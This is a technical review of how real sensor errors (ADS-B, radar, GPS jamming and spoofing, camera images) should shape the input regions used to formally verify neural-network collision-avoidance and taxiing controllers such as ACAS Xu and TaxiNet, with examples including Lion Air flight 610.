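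Bearing is much less accurate. EUROCONTROL put the possible error at 5 to 30 degrees, according to FlightGlobal's *Airborne collision-avoidance systems are 'inappropriate' for self-separation or sequencing says safety bulletin*. TCAS can tolerate this error because it recommends only climbs and descents. The FAA, the US regulator, explains in its TCAS II booklet that the system uses bearing only for the traffic display and can issue advisories without it. The UK regulator, the CAA, cautions in *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* that the displayed bearing is not accurate enough for pilots to start a turn based on it alone. The ACAS Xu networks, however, recommend turns and take bearing as an input.

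MIT Lincoln Laboratory had this problem decades ago, when it studied adding turns to TCAS. Altman and Wood report in *TCAS* that estimates of horizontal miss distance from range and bearing had large errors. Burgess (1994) describes calculating that distance, m, from the range r, the rate ω at which the bearing changes, and the relative speed v. For straight flight, m = r²ω/v. At a range of 30,000 ft and a relative speed of 1,000 ft/s, an error of 0.1 degrees per second in ω changes m by about 1,570 ft, three times the horizontal limit for an NMAC.

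*Impact of Airborne Radar Uncertainties on Detect-and-Avoid Systems' Performance* (Wu and Lee, 2020) lists each radar error as a bias plus or minus a standard deviation. The standard for these radars allows 15 ± 21 m in range and 0.5 ± 1.0 degrees in horizontal angle, while a radar in a flight test achieved 5.5 ± 10 m and 0 ± 0.4 degrees. To turn these figures into input bounds, someone still has to decide how many standard deviations to include. Under the standard, the bias plus two standard deviations gives bounds of 57 m (187 ft) and 2.5 degrees, each of which would contain about 98% of readings if the errors were normally distributed. The standard allows the same error in vertical angle, and 2.5 degrees at one nautical mile is 265 ft, well over the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. Wu and Lee therefore simulated only turns.

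If the intruder has a working transponder, it reports altitude from its own pressure measurement, in steps of 100 ft for older equipment and 25 ft for newer. US rules require the reported altitude to match the aircraft's altimeter within 125 ft with 95% probability.

### Bearing error depends on distance

ADS-B supplies positions, whereas the networks need distances and angles. If Δx and Δy are the differences between the two aircraft's positions, the conversion is:

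ρ = √(Δx² + Δy²)
θ = atan2(Δy, Δx) − ownship heading
ψ = intruder heading − ownship heading

The function atan2 gives the direction of a point from the origin. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues use this conversion in their analysis of ACAS Xu in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*. (Their formula for θ is a half-angle formula missing its factor of 2, so as printed, it would halve the angle to the intruder.) They model sensor error by adding bell-curve noise to the intruder's position, with an "arbitrarily chosen" mean and variance. This is enough to demonstrate a method, but the results do not apply to any particular sensor. Bell-curve noise is also unbounded, so it needs a cut-off before it can define an input region.

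A sideways error of 100 ft shifts the bearing by 0.062 rad (3.6 degrees) at 1,600 ft, but by only 0.002 rad (0.1 degrees) at 50,000 ft. For a position error of up to e in any direction, the largest shift is arcsin(e/ρ), and if e exceeds ρ, the intruder could be at any bearing. The table applies this to ADS-B and compares ADS-B with the other sensors.

| Sensor | Distance bound | Bearing bound at 1,600 ft | Bearing bound at 50,000 ft |
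|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B at minimum accuracy, 95% radius | ±304 ft | ±11° | ±0.35° |
| Radar at minimum accuracy, bias plus two spreads | ±187 ft | ±2.5° | ±2.5° |
| Transponder replies | ±123 to ±246 ft | ±5° to ±30° | ±5° to ±30° |

ADS-B gives a more accurate bearing than radar when the intruder is more than about 7,000 ft away, and a less accurate one when it is closer. The ADS-B row assumes no error in the ownship's position. If that position is only as accurate as the intruder's, the worst-case error in relative position doubles to 608 ft.

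ADS-B velocity must be accurate to better than 10 m/s (33 ft/s). An error of that size can change an intruder's measured speed by up to 33 ft/s. It can also change the measured heading by up to 2 degrees for an intruder flying at 960 ft/s, and by nearly 13 degrees for one flying at 150 ft/s.

Separate limits on distance and bearing form a box that encloses the circle of possible positions, so a proof for the box covers every possible position. At long range the circle fills about 79% of the box, so a counterexample near a corner may be an input that the sensor cannot produce. Strictly, the bounds should describe the output of the state estimator, since that is what the network receives. The estimator averages out some of the random scatter but does not remove a constant bias.

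### Is the advisory right, or only unchanged?

Let s be the true state, z the reading, and εᵢ the error bound for input i. N(z) is the network's advisory for the reading, and A(s) is the set of advisories that are acceptable in the true state. An engineer can ask whether the advisory is right for every true state compatible with a given reading:

N(z) ∈ A(s) for every s with |sᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

Or the engineer can ask whether the advisory is unchanged for every reading compatible with a given true state:

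N(z) = N(s) for every z with |zᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

Checking that the advisory is right takes only one run of the network, on the input z, but requires knowing which advisories are acceptable in each possible true state. Checking that the advisory stays the same throughout a region of inputs doesn't require that information, but a verifier must consider the network's output on the whole region.

Whether sensor error can change the advisory and whether the advisory is safe are separate questions. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would pass the test for an unchanged advisory everywhere but would never prevent a collision. When an intruder is dead ahead, a small error may switch the advisory from "strong left" to "strong right", which fails the test even though either turn would avoid the intruder. Safety requires the network's advisory N(z) to be in the set of acceptable advisories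 A(s) for every true state s in the region and every reading z compatible with s. If A(s) is the same throughout the region, this becomes an ordinary property over the wider region made up of all those readings, and any verifier for these networks can take it as input.

Property 3 is an example, since it requires some turn advisory to rank above "clear of conflict" throughout its input region. The table shows that region widened for an intruder tracked by ADS-B at minimum accuracy. The widened bounds ignore delay and assume the ownship's data are exact.

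| Input | True states in property 3 | Readings the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 1,196 to 2,104 ft |
| θ | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | −0.264 to 0.264 rad |
| ψ | 3.10 to π rad | 3.066 to π, and −π to −3.107 rad |
| v_own | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 980 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 927 to 1,200 ft/s |

The heading needs a second interval because readings just past π wrap around to −π. Speed readings can reach 1,233 ft/s, which is above the network's range, so the system needs a rule for capping them. The new region is about 40 times as large as the old one but still only a millionth of the input box. Allowing for 0.6 seconds of delay would raise the upper limit on distance by up to another 720 ft.

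Widening the input region can also show that a requirement needs a more accurate sensor. Property 5 requires "strong right" when an intruder is 250 to 400 ft away and slightly to the left. No position in that region is more than 156 ft to the left of the ownship's line of flight, so a 304 ft error can put the reading on the right. A mirror-image property would require "strong left" for an intruder on the right. The two widened regions overlap, so no network can satisfy both properties. Category 10 accuracy removes the conflict, because its radius is at most 33 ft and every position in property 5 is at least 50 ft to the left. With a less accurate sensor, the requirement would have to allow either turn in the overlap.

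Conventional software can adjust for sensor error during flight. Wu and Lee tested one such option in DAIDALUS, a reference algorithm for keeping unmanned aircraft clear of other traffic. The option enlarges the protected zone according to the tracker's estimate of its own accuracy, so poorer tracking produces earlier alerts. The prototype networks have no input for accuracy, so they give the same advisory for two readings with the same values, even if one is less accurate.

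### An altitude error can select a different network

Altitude errors matter because they affect τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, which selects the network. If h is the difference in altitude and c the rate at which it is shrinking, a simple estimate is

τ = (|h| − 100) / c

with h in feet and c in feet per second. The 100 is the vertical limit for an NMAC. Two aircraft 700 ft apart vertically and closing at 25 ft/s have a τ of 24 seconds. Suppose the altitude difference could be wrong by 125 ft and the rate by 5 ft/s. The estimate could then fall anywhere from 15.8 to 36.3 seconds. With HorizontalCAS's rule of rounding down, the system might use either the 10-second or the 20-second network.

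Small errors change τ by roughly (Δh + τΔc)/c, so the effect is greatest when the aircraft are closing slowly. If they are 300 ft apart and closing at 5 ft/s, τ is 40 seconds. With the same errors, τ could be as low as 7.5 seconds, or the aircraft might never lose separation. That range covers seven of the nine networks for a given previous advisory. TCAS does a similar calculation, which the FAA describes as estimating the time to closest approach by dividing the range by the closure rate.

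This error can change which network the system uses, so an interval around each of the five inputs does not capture it. The property has to hold on every network the error could select, which takes at most nine proofs for each previous advisory. That is a modest amount of work, and a proof on only one network can miss a change of advisory that occurs when the system switches to another.

### Local robustness in feet and degrees

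Researchers often check whether an advisory is unchanged by using a single tolerance for all inputs. In the definition used by Katz and colleagues, a network is δ-locally robust at a point x if it gives the same advisory at every x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

Limiting the largest difference in any one input gives a box-shaped region centred on the input point x. Reluplex checked one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, with tolerances of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. At three points, the advisory was stable at every tolerance. At the other two, it was stable at 0.025, but Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05.

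They give δ without units. It most likely applies to the scaled inputs that the networks work with, because 0.1 in the original units would mean about an inch of distance but nearly six degrees of angle. The published network files scale each input by subtracting an average and dividing by a constant. Under that scaling, the odd limit of 55,947.691 ft in property 1 is exactly 0.6. Multiplying δ by the constants converts it back:

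| Input | Scaling constant | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 60,261 ft | 603 ft | 3,013 ft | 6,026 ft |
| θ and ψ | 2π rad | 3.6° | 18° | 36° |
| v_own | 1,100 ft/s | 11 ft/s | 55 ft/s | 110 ft/s |
| v_int | 1,200 ft/s | 12 ft/s | 60 ft/s | 120 ft/s |

A tolerance of 0.05 is generous, since it allows a distance error about ten times the 95% radius of the poorest permitted ADS-B. A network that fails at 0.05 may therefore still work with a real sensor. Passing at a small δ is not enough to show that it would, because a single δ does not match the relative sizes of the sensor's distance and bearing errors. At 1,600 ft, the 11-degree bearing error of minimum-accuracy ADS-B needs a δ of about 0.03, which also allows a distance error of more than 1,800 ft, greater than the distance between the two aircraft. At 50,000 ft, the same sensor's position error needs a δ of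 only 0.005. Using a separate bound for each input avoids this mismatch and is no harder to express, since the region is still a box.

Five arbitrary points also say little about the rest of the network. No network that issues more than one advisory can be locally robust everywhere, because somewhere its advisory has to change, and on that border an arbitrarily small error is enough. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness in terms of scores. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂ in the network's range, with p₁ and p₂ the scores of the same advisory,

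‖x₁ − x₂‖∞ ≤ δ implies |p₁ − p₂| ≤ η

for every advisory, where η is the largest permitted change in score. The advisory may still change near a border, but only between options whose scores were already close. Like monotonicity, this compares two runs of the network, so the verifier must handle 600 ReLU units in place of 300 and search the whole input range. Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

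### The largest error a network tolerates

When the sensor is not yet chosen, it is more useful to find how much error the network can tolerate. Reluplex can find this tolerance at a single point by binary search. If the advisory is stable at 0.025 and changes at 0.05, the next test is at 0.0375, and each further test halves the gap. Five tests narrow it to less than 0.001. Larger boxes can take far longer to check. At one of the five points, proving stability took 6 seconds for a tolerance of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1.

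*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) extends the search from single points to a whole test set. The tool starts with a large noise limit and uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to look for noise within that limit that changes a correct classification. If it finds any, it lowers the limit and searches again. The network's noise tolerance is the limit at which the search finds no such noise for any test input. For a small network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia from five genetic measurements, the tolerance was ±11%.

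That figure describes the most fragile test input. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, confirmed it with a faster version of the tool, and their results show that 24 of the 32 correctly classified inputs withstood 40% noise. A second network, for heart disease, had a tolerance below 1%, yet 23 of its 36 inputs withstood 10%. A designer who knew only the overall figure might reject a network that is fragile at only a few inputs. For collision avoidance, it would matter whether noise at those inputs only switches the advisory between two suitable turns, which is harmless, or whether one of the possible advisories leads to an NMAC.

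FANNet's way of measuring noise does not suit aircraft. The noise is a percentage of each input's value, so 11% would allow an error of 176 ft at 1,600 ft and 5,500 ft at 50,000 ft, but no bearing error for an intruder dead ahead, where θ is zero. The 2019 search also considered only whole percentages, so it did not strictly prove its result for the values in between. Neither paper measured the noise tolerance of the ACAS Xu networks, although the later one checked some of their safety properties.

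A version for aircraft could start from the sensor's own bounds and multiply all of them by a common factor λ. The largest λ for which

N(z) = N(s) for every z with |zᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ λεᵢ

is the network's margin at s. A value of 1.5 would mean that the sensor could be 50% worse without affecting the advisory, and a value below 1 that the sensor is not good enough to guarantee a stable advisory there. Replacing N(z) = N(s) with N(z) ∈ A(s) gives the margin for a correct advisory, which is the more relevant one for safety.

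It also helps to know which input is responsible when a network fails. FANNet's counterexamples show the noise on each input when the classification changed, and Naseer and colleagues suggest using the most precise measurements for the sensitive inputs. In the leukaemia network, no counterexample in the 2019 study had positive noise on the fifth input, which suggested that the network was insensitive to it. The faster tool collected many more counterexamples, and a few had positive noise on that input. A sensor designer who had relaxed the input's accuracy based on the 2019 study would have relied on an incomplete set of counterexamples. The reliable check is to widen the bound on that input, keep the others at their normal bounds, and use the verifier to prove that the output still does not change.

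## How real sensor errors depart from the bounds

The proofs in the previous section hold only while every error stays within its bound. Engineers often set that bound at three standard deviations, or 3σ, where σ measures the typical size of an error. If errors follow a bell curve, a single value stays within 3σ of the truth 99.73% of the time. That sounds close to certain, but the ACAS Xu networks take five inputs and receive new ones every second. Two aircraft closing at 900 knots take 40 seconds to cover the networks' ten-mile range, so one encounter involves 200 values. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of them breaks its bound is

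1 − 0.9973²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42

In about 42% of such encounters, then, the network runs at least once on an input the proof doesn't cover. It may still give a suitable advisory, and a single bad advisory may do no harm, but neither follows from the proof.

### Long tails

Errors in many sensors have longer tails than a bell curve, meaning that large errors are more common. Widening the bounds therefore solves the problem less quickly than it would if errors followed the curve. For example, a reflected radio signal can produce one reading far from the rest. The table compares a bell-curve sensor with one that is equally accurate on 99 values in 100 but has a standard deviation five times as large on the remaining one.

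| Bound on each input | Size of the five-input region | Chance of leaving it in 40 s, bell curve | Chance with the longer tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1 | 42% | 81% |
| 4σ | 4.2 times larger | 1.3% | 58% |
| 5σ | 12.9 times larger | 0.01% | 47% |

At 5σ the two sensors differ by a factor of about 4,000, but a few hundred test readings would hardly distinguish them. An analyst might even delete the two or three odd values as outliers.

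The US rule for ADS-B transmitters allows larger rare errors than a bell curve would predict. If position errors followed a bell curve with a 95% radius of 304 ft, only one reading in ten million would be off by more than about 705 ft. The rule allows 1,215 ft at that probability. The 304 ft and 1,215 ft radii are limits, and a good receiver may do far better, but an engineer can't work out how likely large errors are from the 95% figure alone.

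### Errors that persist

A constant bias leaves less room within the bound for random error. The radar standard in the previous section allows a bias of 0.5 degrees in horizontal angle and a standard deviation of 1 degree. With that bias, 0.64% of readings would fall outside a bound of ±3 degrees, against 0.27% without it, and the chance of at least one such reading in 40 seconds would rise from 10% to 23%. Averaging 40 independent readings would reduce the standard deviation of the random error to 0.16 degrees but would not reduce the bias, which amounts to 262 ft at a range of 30,000 ft.

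Many errors fall between a constant bias and fresh noise every second, because they change slowly. The 42% figure assumed independent errors, so it no longer applies. In a simple model, all five errors keep their values for a set time and then change to new, unrelated ones:

| Errors change every | Chance of leaving the 3σ region in 40 s | Usual length of an excursion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 42% | 1 second |
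| 5 seconds | 10% | 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 5.3% | 10 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 1.3% | the whole encounter |

The average time outside the region is the same in every row, about half a second per encounter. Correlation makes excursions rarer but longer, which is probably worse for collision avoidance. An aircraft that follows a wrong "strong left" advisory for one second turns 3 degrees, and the next one can correct it. After ten seconds it has turned 30 degrees, and at 900 knots of closing speed the intruder is 15,000 ft closer. A designer who looked only at the chance of leaving the region would rate the sensor with slowly changing errors as safer.

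A slow drift in the error can also mislead without breaking a bound. Suppose the bearing error moves from +1 degree to −1 degree over 20 seconds. Every reading is within ±1 degree of the truth, but the bearing appears to change by an extra 0.1 degrees per second. Burgess, Altman and Wood found that errors in estimated miss distance depend strongly on errors in the bearing rate, and in the previous section's example a rate error of this size shifted the estimate by about 1,570 ft. An interval around each reading can't describe this problem, because the problem lies in how the error changes from one reading to the next.

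### Delays and lost readings

A delay acts like a bias along the intruder's path, and the bias grows with the intruder's speed. The uncorrected delay that the ADS-B rule permits produces a position error of 576 ft for a fast intruder, but only 90 ft for one flying at 150 ft/s.

Readings can also stop altogether. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes this happening on the Boeing 737 MAX that later crashed as Lion Air flight 610. Three days before the accident, on a flight from Tianjin to Manado, the captain's altitude and airspeed data became invalid in cruise when the measured air temperature reached about −20°C, and stayed invalid until landing. The same thing happened on the next flight. The data were then valid on two short flights between Denpasar and Lombok, but failed again on the following flight to Manado. A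 model that gives each reading a fixed chance of being lost would miss this pattern, because the data fail in certain conditions and then stay lost for the rest of the flight.

During a gap in sensor readings, a tracker has to predict the intruder's position from its last known speed and heading. If an intruder flying at 800 ft/s starts a turn of 3 degrees per second just as its signal disappears, the prediction is off to the side by about 520 ft after 5 seconds and 2,000 ft after 10. The bound on position error therefore has to grow with the time since the last reading, or the system has to stop relying on the prediction.

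### Interference with satellite navigation

The 42% calculation also assumed that the five inputs err independently. But with ADS-B, all the horizontal inputs can depend on satellite signals, as can the ownship's position. Jamming blocks those signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. A spoofed receiver can report a wrong position with no warning in the cockpit.

If a false signal shifts both aircraft's computed positions by the same amount, the errors cancel and the network receives the correct distance. The relative position is wrong by two miles, about 40 times the 95% radius, if the signal shifts only one aircraft's position by that amount. TCAS also measures the distance to the intruder from transponder replies, without relying on satellites, so comparing that distance with the one computed from the positions could expose the error. However, IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite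 System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists loss of TCAS as well as false ADS-B positions among the possible effects of interference.

Loss of the GPS signal is no longer rare. IATA counts these losses using data recorded by aircraft rather than pilots' reports. The rate rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover, far longer than any encounter. On 25 November 2026, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, listed 43 regions of airspace as affected in the previous week.

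Counts of spoofing are less reliable. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a digest of an *Aviation Week* article, reports that EASA knew of about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, but that the true number may be 50 times higher. Other totals cover different areas and mix jamming with spoofing. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) cites a report that six European states prepared for the UN's aviation agency, which counted almost 123,000 affected flights. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported suspected spoofing of more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March 2026.

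A worldwide average is a poor estimate of one flight's exposure to interference, because interference is concentrated in certain places. Long-haul operators told *Aviation Week* that almost all their flights from Europe to Asia and the Middle East encounter it. Interference is a normal operating condition on those routes, and two aircraft that meet there are likely to experience it at the same time.

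Jamming is easier to handle than spoofing because it usually shows in the data. Each ADS-B message carries an integrity category, from 11 (the true position is within 7.5 m) down to 0 (it may be more than 20 nautical miles away). EASA treats 7 as the border between good and bad when detecting jamming. To detect spoofing, it looks for consecutive positions that would require an impossible speed. A spoofer that moves the false position gradually would pass that test, so a system that takes its error bound from the broadcast category could place a narrow bound around a false position.

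### The faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610

Engineers in Denpasar responded to the lost air data by replacing the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The replacement read about 21 degrees wrong, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. The left and right sensors differed by a steady 21 degrees on the next two flights, the second of which crashed. KNKT found no failure signal for the left sensor in the flight recorder, and the alert for disagreement between the sensors wasn't available on the aircraft.

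A conventional control function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when the angle of attack appears too high, relied on that one sensor. It commanded nose-down trim at least 26 times on the last flight. The pilots commanded nose-up trim at least 34 times but lost control, and all 189 people on board died. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

A bound of a few σ would not have covered this error. Even if a healthy sensor had a standard deviation of one degree, the chance of a 21-degree error under a normal distribution would be below one in 10⁹⁰. A constant offset also adds no scatter, so the noise in the reading would not have revealed the fault. Widening an input bound to include such faults would usually make the region too large for any useful property to hold throughout it. Designers need a separate analysis of how often each sensor fails, how the system detects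 the failure, and what it does next.

The fault also affected airspeed and altitude, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct them. On the accident flight, the left and right instruments differed by 10 to 15 knots in airspeed and 200 to 500 ft in altitude. A collision avoidance network fed from the left side would have received an ownship speed with a small error of about 20 ft/s. The altitude error is more serious because it exceeds the 125 ft bound used in the previous section and could lead the system to select the wrong one of the 45 networks.

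### What the state estimator changes

The network receives estimates from a state estimator, not raw sensor readings, so its input errors are the errors in those estimates. Suppose a simple estimator adds 70% of its old estimate to 30% of the new reading each second. For a quantity that isn't changing, this cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to 42%, so the input bounds could shrink. But each error includes 70% of the previous one, so large errors last longer. A single reading that is 1,000 ft off shifts the estimate by 300 ft, then 210 ft, then 147 ft, instead of disappearing after a second. The estimator doesn't reduce a constant bias at all. Real trackers also estimate speed and can discard implausible readings, but they too combine old errors with new ones. Input bounds should therefore come from the estimator's recorded output, with the sensor's data sheet as a check.

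In ACAS X, imperfect, noisy sensors leave the aircraft's positions and speeds uncertain (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). The tracker expresses this uncertainty as a probability distribution over states, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, an overview of the same programme. The choice of advisory depends on several of these states, so a proof about the network at one point estimate covers only part of the decision.

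Proving a property for every possible state is enough when the property requires one particular advisory to be best. It may not be enough for property 3, which requires only that *some* turn score better than clear of conflict, because the best turn may differ from state to state. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The scores below are invented, lower scores are better, and the weak turns are left out.

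| Advisory | Intruder slightly right | Intruder slightly left | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear of conflict | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| strong left | 5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| strong right | 30 | 5 | 17.5 |

A turn scores better than clear of conflict in both states, so the network satisfies property 3 in each, but the system still issues a clear-of-conflict advisory. A well-designed score table should prevent this by penalising clear of conflict heavily at short range, but property 3 doesn't check the size of the penalty.

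An engineer can close the gap in two ways. The first is to prove that one particular turn scores better than "clear of conflict" throughout the region, although there may be no such turn when the intruder is dead ahead. The second is to analyse several copies of the network together, one for each sampled state, and check the weighted total of their outputs. With ten samples, the verifier would have to handle 3,000 ReLU units instead of 300, and the engineer would also have to specify which sets of states and weights the tracker can produce. Neither approach helps against spoofing, which can place every sample near the same false position.

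### What wider bounds cost

Julian and Kochenderfer measured the effect of allowing for sensor error in HorizontalCAS, an open-source imitation of ACAS Xu. They divided the possible encounters into 74.1 million small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell, which took 227 hours of processor time. Assuming perfect sensors and tightly limited turn rates, they proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart. They then enlarged each cell by 5% of its distance from the ownship to represent position errors of up to 5%.

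The verifier took about a hundred times longer, and the proof of safety failed. Many enlarged cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right" after any previous advisory, so the analysis couldn't rule out the system reversing its advisories repeatedly until the aircraft collided. The method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell can occur anywhere in it, so the real networks might never do this. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily in training or blocking repeated ones in software.

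The 5% allowance wasn't extreme either. At a range of one nautical mile, it equals the 304 ft radius of minimum-accuracy ADS-B. At 1,600 ft it permits only 80 ft of error, so for that sensor the analysis was too lenient at close range, where an error matters most.

### Probabilities in place of a fixed region

Probabilistic verification replaces the fixed region with a distribution of inputs and bounds the probability of an acceptable output. An ordinary proof over a fixed region already gives a crude bound of this kind. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a proof over the 3σ region shows that the output is acceptable with a probability of at least 98.66% per reading. The true probability may be higher, because the output may also be acceptable for some inputs outside the region.

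The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* does give that credit. It divides the inputs into boxes, and a verifier sorts them into safe, unsafe and undecided. Because the boxes don't overlap, their probabilities add up:

lower bound = total probability of the safe boxes
upper bound = 1 − total probability of the unsafe boxes

The method repeatedly splits the most probable undecided box, using sample points to guess where the border between safe and unsafe outputs lies. On nine ACAS Xu networks it took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. The probability of meeting the altered version of property 2 described earlier was between 98.5% and 100% for network N₁,₆ and between 92.3% and 97.2% for N₃,₁, so N₃,₁ violates it with a probability of at least 2.8%. Because the property was altered, these runs test the method and don't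 measure danger in flight.

The undecided share was between 1.5% and 7.6%, which is much too large to support a claim of one failure in ten million. The search also ignored boxes with a probability below one in 100,000. The experiments assume that the inputs follow independent bell curves because this is the most popular noise model, and they use no measurements from an aircraft. The method can handle errors that are correlated between inputs, but not errors that are correlated from one second to the next, because it considers one execution at a time.

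Other studies weight every point in a region equally. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound (2024)* does this to bound the probability of violating the original property 2. *The #DNN-Verification Problem (2023)* counts unsafe inputs and finds that network N₂,₇ violates the property on at least 2.35% of the region. This percentage is more informative than a verdict of "false", but it isn't a failure rate. If the violations form one cluster, an encounter that passes through it could have a run of bad outputs, while most encounters would have none.

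### Bounds fitted to data

Conformal prediction derives a bound from recorded errors without assuming a bell curve. The engineer sorts N recorded errors by size and takes the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the accepted chance of a larger error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 errors and α = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest. The next error stays within it with a probability of at least 99%, provided that the new and old errors are exchangeable, which means that any order of them is equally likely. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 recorded errors, so a chance of one in ten million would take ten million of them.

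Successive readings in one flight aren't exchangeable. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to calibrate each time step separately on many recorded runs and divide α among the steps. A 5% chance of any excursion in 40 seconds allows 0.125% for each second, which requires at least 799 recorded encounters. Dividing α among five inputs as well raises the minimum to 3,999. The resulting bounds hold under any correlation but are often very wide. An alternative is to record only the largest scaled error in each encounter. The minimum for a 5% chance is then 19 encounters, but with only 19 the bound would be the largest scaled error recorded.

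Geng and colleagues narrow the bounds by letting them depend on the state of the vehicle. A search algorithm divides the possible states into regions, each with its own error bound, so poor sensing in one region doesn't widen the bound in the others. Waite, Geng and colleagues first tried this in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Geng and colleagues later added a small racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the set of positions the car might reach was smaller than with time-dependent bounds. However, verification takes more work, because the verifier must follow several branches whenever the vehicle could be in more than one region.

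Neither test involved an aircraft, but state-dependent bounds suit aviation because the bearing error of ADS-B depends strongly on distance. The 5% allowance in HorizontalCAS was also state-dependent, though Julian and Kochenderfer chose the percentage rather than fitting it to a sensor.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), Lin, Pinto and Bansal did fit bounds to an aviation system, but without the conformal correction. Their simulated aircraft taxis at 5 m/s while a neural network estimates its sideways offset and heading from camera images. They chose error bounds that covered a given share of the errors on a set of test images, then computed whether the worst errors within those bounds could push the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds. The analysis treats the camera, estimator and controller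 as one system, with the error as an outside input. It showed that the system was safe for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but some controllers with different steering settings remained safe.

The remaining 0.32% matters because the controller uses many images. If the images were independent, the chance of at least one larger error in 20 seconds would be 6% at one image per second and 47% at ten. A single larger error would rarely be enough to drive the aircraft off the runway, because the proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. A long run of larger errors might be enough, which again makes correlation between images important.

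### Testing a fitted bound on new flights

A bound fitted to one set of flights should be tested on entirely separate flights, because readings from the same flight share biases and would make the test too easy. If a bound is meant to hold throughout 99% of flights, errors should exceed it in about five of 500 new flights. If they exceed it in 12, the bound is almost certainly too narrow, since a correct one would be exceeded in 12 or more flights only about once in 200 such tests. If they never exceed it in the 500 flights, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true share of flights exceeding the bound is below about 0.6%. Showing in the same way that this share is below one in a million would take about three million flights in which errors never exceed the bound.

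A bound that holds on 99% of all flights could still fail on a tenth of those with an older transponder, if such flights are uncommon. An overall count can hide these failures, but separate counts by equipment, distance and region would reveal them. Plotting the errors over time would too, and would also show how long they stay outside the bound.

Passing the test supports the bound only while conditions stay the same. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction (2024)*, a survey, recommends robust versions of the method when errors in service may differ from those in simulation. These versions widen the bound to allow for a limited change in the error distribution, and someone has to choose that limit. GPS losses per flight doubled between 2021 and 2025, so a bound that passed its test on 2021 flights could have been out of date by 2025, even with the same receivers.

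## Defining input regions for cameras

The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities, so an engineer can give each one a range and an error bound. A network that steers by camera has one input for every pixel. Each pixel's brightness has a known range, but no set of limits on individual pixels separates pictures of a runway from other pictures.

The usual test case is TaxiNet, an experimental controller that steers a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan along a runway at 5 m/s using a camera on the right wing. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe how it works. (This is Sydney Katz; the first author of the Reluplex paper is Guy Katz.) Software crops each image, converts it to grey and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels, which gives the network 128 inputs. The network estimates the aircraft's cross-track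 position p, which is its distance to one side of the centreline, and its heading error θ, which is the angle between its heading and the centreline. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle φ:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is in metres and the angles are in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 m off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the rule steers 8.1 degrees back towards it.

### Regions of pixel values

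The simplest region for a camera is the one used for local robustness, where each pixel of a chosen image can change by up to ε. Nearly all of this region consists of noisy images, because each pixel can change independently, whereas a change in lighting brightens or darkens many pixels together. If an image were picked at random from such a region around a 128-pixel TaxiNet image, the chance that every pixel had brightened by at least half of ε, or that every pixel had darkened by that much, would be 2 × (1/4)¹²⁸, which is below one in 10⁷⁶. A proof has to hold for the noisy images too, so it can fail because of an image that no camera would produce.

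The region also leaves out ordinary changes such as fog, glare and worn markings, which alter some pixels a great deal. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a painted line fades from 0.9 to 0.4, the brightness of the tarmac around it. The region needs an ε of 0.5 to cover that change. But every brightness is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the region around any image would include a uniform mid-grey image. That grey image would therefore fall in the regions around views from both the left and right edges of the runway, and no single steering angle is suitable for both.

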